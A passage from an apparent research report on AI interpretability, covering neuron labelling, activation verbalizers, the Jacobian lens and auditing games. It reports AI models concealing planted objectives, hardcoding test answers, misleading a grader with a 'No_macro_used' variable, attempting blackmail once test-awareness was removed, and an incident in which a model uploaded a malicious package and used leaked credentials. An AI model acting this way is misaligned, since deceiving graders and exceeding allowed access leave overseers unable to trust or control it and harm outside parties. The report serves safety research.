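The scoring rules are also more generous. A neuron with one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative would count as two clean poles. The score also depends heavily on how weak the activations the auditor examines are. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the auditor has to decide whether these belong to the same job. In small samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent. He advises against relying too much on any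 single score, and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

Generous scoring cannot explain the whole rise, because a 0 in 2023 meant the rater had no hypothesis about a neuron. But we cannot tell how much of the rise came from the tools, the models or the scoring rules without scoring the same models using both methods.

The audit also needs a comparison with an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. If an auditor also found "one main job" for many neurons in an untrained network, the 90 per cent figure would be much less impressive.

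### Goodfire's larger test

Some evidence in favor of neurons predates the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used them to trace circuits. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most. Because AlexNet is an older design, this result could fit Cammarata's view that newer designs are easier to read.

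Goodfire published its technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and tests three ways neurons could have been unusable.

If a model relied on weak activity in huge numbers of neurons, labels for strong activations would leave most of what it does unexplained. To test this, the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on every token, within the blocks of neurons that ran for that token. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. A small rise in loss can accompany a real drop in ability, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4 dictionary, but the result suggests that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations.

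A neuron might also have too many roles to list. To check, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

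Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using only the description, an AI judge could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is fairly easy for a neuron about Colorado, since random text seldom mentions Colorado. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with a simulation based on the description. The simulation undid 73 per cent as much of the damage as the best possible replacement would have. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

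This is much stronger evidence than the audit, because a vague or invented description would not restore the model's performance. But the test covers only one neuron at a time, and only when it is strongly active. The remaining 27 per cent could also matter when a computation uses thousands of neurons.

The results may also depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help in situations nobody has anticipated. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

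### Judging neurons by their output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the writer of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. An automated description of the neuron, based on when it is active, did not mention John.

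In the absolute-value toy networks, shared neurons sent false signals that other neurons had to cancel. If language models computed this way, their neurons would often add two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap's main result is that this happened in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The estimate depends on how completely their tool can read a neuron's output, but it comes from outside Goodfire and uses a different method.

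They also moved a neuron's output to other layers to test whether its meaning changed, and it stayed roughly the same across most of them. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

If each fact is a combination of related concepts, the same neurons can contribute to many facts without serving unrelated functions. This helps answer the objection that a model stores more facts than it has neurons, so it must use overlapping sets of neurons to represent them.

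Linsefors gives other reasons to expect superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The stream needs compression more because all the layers share it. A model with 50 layers of typical width has about 200 neurons for every entry in the stream. Neurons could correct the errors that overlap causes, but she thinks this probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also notes that Goodfire's parameter decomposition, VPD, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons, so the components wouldn't need to overlap. However, that result comes from a model with only 67 million weights, and the method could have missed rarely used components.

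If she is right, the toy models were a good guide to how networks store features but a poor guide to how networks compute with them. Adler and Shavit's lower bounds had already suggested this.

### Bigger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the study found how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

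Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose by a factor of

$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

The number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, with increases ranging from a factor of 1.4 in Granite to a factor of about six in Qwen3. Each neuron may be getting easier to read while the full explanation of a single token gets longer. A particular behaviour might still depend on far fewer neurons, since this test required the model to predict all kinds of text well.

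The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent. Tigges and colleagues left one block of neurons, the shared expert, untouched because it runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included this block, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because a component called the router sends similar tokens to the same block. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. The study did not yet include this check for the model Goodfire used, where the choice of block depends much less on the token itself.

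### Labels are not an explanation of the computation

Some researchers saw the essay as a historic moment. Others were unimpressed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how top models work. He also thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

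Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He agreed that the news was not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. The November studies tested descriptions by intervening on models, which addresses the complaint about a hunch fairly well but Hilton's objection much less.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because labelling a neuron is very different from understanding a computation. A label describes when a neuron is active or what it adds to the residual stream. To understand the computation, a researcher also has to know how other neurons and attention heads produce that activity, and how the neuron's output combines with everything else in the stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking circuit, ten features had clear labels such as "35 to 55 characters", but researchers understood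 how the model compares counts only when they treated the features together as a curve.

The weights do not provide the missing account automatically. A neuron affects a later one through the dot product of its output with the later neuron's input weights. Suppose that 100,000 equally active neurons write to a stream with 5,000 dimensions in random directions. Their accidental effects on a later neuron would typically add up to

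$$\sqrt{\frac{100{,}000}{5{,}000}} \approx 4.5$$

times the effect of one neuron that is perfectly aligned with it. A trained model must keep this noise much lower to work at all, but many accidental connections remain. The same interference affects connections between features, so a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it matters. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the team instead measured each weight's effect on the output and whether that effect helped or harmed the model's predictions, and it did so in a transformer with one layer.

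### What the essay changes about the count

Cammarata does not say how many advances are missing, so any number has to be inferred from his argument. If he is right, the field no longer needs one of them, a method for finding the right units in MLP layers. This would help because a list of neurons is complete, while a dictionary of SAE features can leave things out. The neurons' outputs also add up exactly to the layer's output, so circuits traced through them would have no error terms like those that hid the trigger for Haiku's refusal. Neurons may already be useful as detectors and auditing aids, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

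Readable neurons would also be a welcome surprise, and one of the field's best documented, because Elhage and colleagues had published the opposite view, that real networks imitate much larger ones by overlapping features across neurons.

Even if neurons are readable, researchers would still need to explain attention and the residual stream, and to work out how labelled neurons combine. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP layers as already fairly tractable, but expects to need separate methods for the residual stream and for attention.

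Unexplained poles would also matter for ruling out deception. Gemma 3's largest model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.6 million poles. If 2 to 4 per cent of those were unexplained, as in Qwen3-32B, there would be roughly 50,000 to 100,000 left to check.

If Cammarata is wrong, the labels are loose summaries, and the computation depends on combinations of neurons that they do not capture. The field would then still need a way to find the right units, which sparse autoencoders have not provided, and the number of advances needed would be the same as before the essay. The evidence so far favours a middle position, in which most strong activations of MLP neurons have a short, useful description but superposition still complicates the connections between neurons. The 90 per cent figure is still Goodfire's own estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test next.

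## Can a model's internal activity be translated into words?

Labelling a model's neurons and features leaves researchers with thousands of short descriptions to piece together. Since 2024, several groups have tried to skip this work by training language models to describe another model's activations directly. These models, called activation verbalizers, take in an activation, which is a list of numbers, and describe it in ordinary sentences.

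### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, trained further to answer questions about the original model's activations. To build one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in a prompt, followed by a question such as whether a text is positive. After the copy's second layer, they add an activation $v$ from the original model to the residual stream $h$ at each placeholder:

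$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The rescaling makes the added list as long as the one already there, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the instructions a chat model had received, and others asked yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest asked the oracle to predict the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from, a task that needs no labels. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on an H100 chip.

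In the main tests, the oracle had to report information that was not in the text. One test was to find a secret word in models whose outputs hint at the word but never include it. The oracle succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such tasks, oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that used only the model's outputs.

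An oracle might get some answers right by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text, without learning anything about the model's processing. To rule out this shortcut, known as text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name and asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. Oracles therefore read some information that the text does not contain, but they miss most of it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and finds faults in two of the three kinds of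 training data.

Oracles also answer when they have little information, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. They can make up an answer based on what the question suggests. When a team at Anthropic trained its own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

### Turning activations into text and back

The same team developed a method that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation $\hat h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

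$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many texts. Always guessing $\bar h$ gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives a score of 1. The reconstructor receives only the text, so the score is low if the verbalizer's description leaves out too much. Training improves the verbalizer by trial and error, rewarding descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

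The score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The score reached 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training.

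The readable sentences could still have contained a private code shared by the two models. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description can also change what the original model does. Claude Opus 4.6, like Haiku before it, plans to end a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The team rewrote the description of that plan to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

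That edit might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit added no numbers. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

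### Right themes, wrong details

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims that the descriptions made about a text and compare them with the text. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and gives little weight to single details.

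Reconstruction is a weak check on individual claims, because a description can score well even when some of its details are invented. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. False claims also helped more when they were related to the text. For example, naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

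Claims about the model's own processing can't be checked against a text. The team indirectly tested one important case, whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested in its written output. Steering the model towards or away from an internal direction for being tested changed this rate as expected. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations the team rewrote.

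These results support the general trend but not the exact percentages. In an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the method detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement did not mention it.

The verbalizer is a large network that nobody can fully explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a claim, and that the verbalizer might infer things the activation does not contain. They argue that it has less material for such guesses than a model that reads the whole transcript, because it sees only one activation and is not asked a question that could contain hints. They also check important findings with other methods. In one case, the user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool that was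 rigged to return 492, but Opus reported the correct answer, 491. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and an attribution graph showed the same thing.

Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. Researchers can train question-answering oracles only on cases where they already know the answer, so they have to rely on generalisation for everything else. The autoencoder does not need labels, but the summaries it starts from may bias its output. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of hidden triggers, which a model might be unable to describe even when other tools can detect them. Omissions can also depend on the layer. When a verbalizer was trained on a layer just before the middle of a model with a hidden objective, its output mentioned the objective,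 but the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper approach does not use a second language model at all, so there is no writer to make things up. The older logit lens applies a model's unembedding to a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. This often gives nonsense in early layers, which represent information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which first converts the activation into the form that the last layer uses. The conversion table for layer $\ell$ is

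$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much each number in the final residual stream at token $t'$ changes when a number in layer $\ell$ at token $t$ changes very slightly. The team averages this over 1,000 prompts, all starting tokens $t$, and all tokens $t'$ from $t$ onwards. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they compute

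$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding, "norm" rescales the list and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either now or later.

Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one prompt. For example, the activation for "spider" raises the probability of "eight" in a question about a spider's legs, but not in most other texts. After averaging, its clearest effect should be on the probability of the word "spider".

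Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer. The team calls the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They found that about 25 directions are typically active at a time. These account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is near the top of the lens's list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations, its answer changed from 8 to 6. If an activation contains 3 units of the spider direction and 0.5 of the ant direction, the swap gives it 0.5 of spider and 3 of ant, and changes nothing outside those two directions.

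In 50 questions of this kind, swapping the middle step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the spider direction already contains some of the answer "8".

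The lens is designed to find directions that affect what the model says, so the team also needed evidence that other directions do not carry the reasoning just as well. They calculated a direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6 per cent when the team also held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space.

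In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, a normal swap worked 76 times and a double-strength swap 101 times. Success varied a lot by type of concept. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, possibly because the model doesn't represent small numbers along these word directions.

The model does much of its work without using the J-space. The team gave it Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

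The line-breaking task gave a similar result. When the team asked the model for the length of a line, a number appeared in the lens, and swapping it changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the model only had to break lines in the right place, no number appeared and the same swap had no effect. The model must track the count in both cases, and researchers had already found the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to do it, a mechanism the lens would have missed.

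This limits what an overseer can conclude from an empty reading. The J-space paper warns that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space just as line-breaking does. The lens also handles only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its lists of words do not show how the concepts relate. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and most lists from the first third of the model are noise.

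When the lens does pick up relevant concepts, they can affect serious decisions. In the blackmail evaluation, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario. After the team removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 responses.

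The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once, but the paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human global workspace.

### Asking the model itself

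A model might also be able to report on its activations without a special tool. Jack Lindsey tested this in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for the word's concept. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the direction, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identify the concept correctly.

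Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. The injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which suggests that a general bias towards yes does not explain the result. Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They attribute the ability mostly to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

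Even the successful reports contain unverified details. After Lindsey injected a direction for text in capital letters, the model correctly linked it to shouting but also called it "overly intense", which cannot be checked with this experiment. Explaining the set-up to the model also helped it report injections. When Lindsey just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

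The J-space experiments identified part of the mechanism in a similar test. Disabling the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that best carry J-space content from token to token cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. The reports therefore depend at least partly on real internal signals. But a method that misses four injections in five is a poor detector, and a deceptive model could choose not to report what it noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may be more honest than the model it describes, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction.

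### Emotion concepts

Researchers can also look for a whole family of concepts chosen in advance. In April 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, reported finding internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dejan AI, a company that tried to repeat the study on Google's Gemma4-31B, wrote in *Do All Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that there were 171 of them, arranged roughly from negative to positive. The method uses generated stories, ten for each emotion on each of 100 topics. Adding an emotion's direction to the activations, a causal test called steering, changed how the model behaved.

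Readings of these directions still need interpretation. As the J-space paper notes, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same direction represents an emotion whether the emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant, so one can't tell from a high reading for desperation who is supposed to be desperate.

### Why these tools were a surprise

After the toy models, researchers planned to find a network's features and then use them to learn what the network was doing. Verbalizers can reveal some of what a network is doing without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with a verbalizer could discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing its training data. A sparse autoencoder trained at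 the same layer, also on general text, did not reliably help them.

This surprise is less well documented than the one about readable neurons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their training "surprisingly effective" and say it might have failed by producing a private code or by copying out the input, but they published these expectations along with the results. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, so some researchers evidently thought it might work. The introspection result was unplanned in a different way, because the ability had "emerged without training", as Lindsey told Transformer in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*.

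Activation verbalizers count as a major advance under this report's definition. They let a researcher ask an open question about a single activation and get a readable hypothesis, whereas a probe needs a concept chosen in advance and a sparse autoencoder needs someone to interpret its features. The Jacobian lens is less clearly a major advance, because researchers had already used the logit lens to find and change unspoken intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The Jacobian lens made that approach more reliable and showed how much of the reasoning passes through a small set of word-like directions. Neither tool explains how a model computes one concept from another, so they reduce the need for a full decomposition only when it is enough to know what the model represents.

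## What has interpretability done for safety so far?

A true finding from an interpretability tool adds nothing to safety if someone could have learned it by talking to the model. Black-box methods use only a model's outputs and written reasoning, while white-box methods also read its internals. To judge what interpretability has contributed, we need to know how black-box methods did on the same task. Few published cases include that comparison, and in those that do, interpretability often compares poorly.

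### The auditing game of March 2025

The exercise Amodei described, in which teams look for a flaw planted in a model, is called an auditing game. Anthropic ran a well-known one in March 2025 that matches his description. The planted flaw was a hidden objective to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this objective. It first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

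Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result doesn't show whether they needed interpretability, and human teams can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer. Later experiments used AI agents instead, because they can repeat it with different tools.

In the first such experiments, agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which an auditor with the training data could search for directly.

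Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a verbalizer that had never trained on those documents, although it had started as a copy of the audited model. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations. Some descriptions labelled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

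Plain text search also did very well. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The verbalizer gave them no benefit. It helped agents that had all the training data, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to have started. It also helped agents with no training data, which could only talk to the model and read its internals.

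So the verbalizer helped most when the auditor lacked the right documents or looked in the wrong place. It did not help agents find many more of the individual biases. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the tool being tested.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

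One planted objective is too few to compare tools properly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each one in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

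An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the team tested what each extra tool added:

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
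| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three techniques did better than chatting only when the helper model generated many varied prompts. Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones.

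Other white-box tools were better. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the strongest. SAEs and the logit lens helped little.

In one case, an SAE helped the chatting agent substantially, but other tools helped it more. A model had learned to be sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs without these tools. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8 runs, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

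In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent used that clue to identify the behavior.

Some of the white-box tools' poor results came from how the agent used them. One model wrote code that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers, and its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions. Instead of following this good clue, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made better use of it.

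It is also unclear how far results from planted behaviours apply to ones that arise naturally. Brief extra training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which probably makes white-box tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

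A cooperative model can also make white-box tools look good, because an agent with a new tool may ask better questions and the model may answer them. To separate the tool's contribution from the model's answers, *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow simple decision rules and varied whether the models explained their rules truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method.

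This suggests that interpretability is most useful when a model will not explain its own behavior. There is some evidence that black-box methods struggle in such cases. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on capability tests.

### Audits before release

Developers also use these tools on faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

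Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five such transcripts. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

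This is one of the best cases so far, because the data confirmed a guess based on the model's internals. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to guesses made without looking at the internals, since someone who knew only that the model answered English prompts in Russian might also have suspected a translation error.

In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the verbalizer helped to explain a violation that was already visible in the model's script. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Anyone who read the script might well guess the motive. The verbalizer's descriptions supported that guess, since they referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model had not written any of this down.

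SAE-style features gave similar hints about other episodes. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found features for concealment and strategic manipulation active while the model broke rules. Anthropic writes in the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware of transgressing. Such readings help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation, but features can be active for reasons their labels do not suggest.

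These audits have most regularly used interpretability to check whether models recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better at recognising tests than earlier models, which made it hard to tell whether the model behaved well in general or only when it suspected a test. In the J-space experiments, Sonnet 4.5 began to attempt blackmail when researchers removed its internal representation of the scenario as fake, which showed that the concern was justified.

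For Opus 4.6, the verbalizer found signs of this awareness on several evaluations where the model never wrote about being tested. A simpler, black-box alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might also work, but they prefer the verbalizer because it has less material to guess from and may be more honest than the model. Those reasons don't show that it works better.

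### Investigating the 2026 cyber incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's live database.

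Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the central question was whether it believed this. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that it did. The September investigation checked by reading the model's written reasoning, asking it follow-up questions, rerunning it from edited transcripts, and using interpretability. The first three methods, which are black-box, produced most of the evidence.

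The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1 per cent of the original's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but its reasoning in context was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation.

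The investigators also reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility in 88 per cent of reruns, compared with about 11 per cent without the evidence. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the evidence. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when a line of output explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

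For the white-box part, the investigators used verbalizers and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. They gave more weight to concepts that appeared in both tools' results. The results "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

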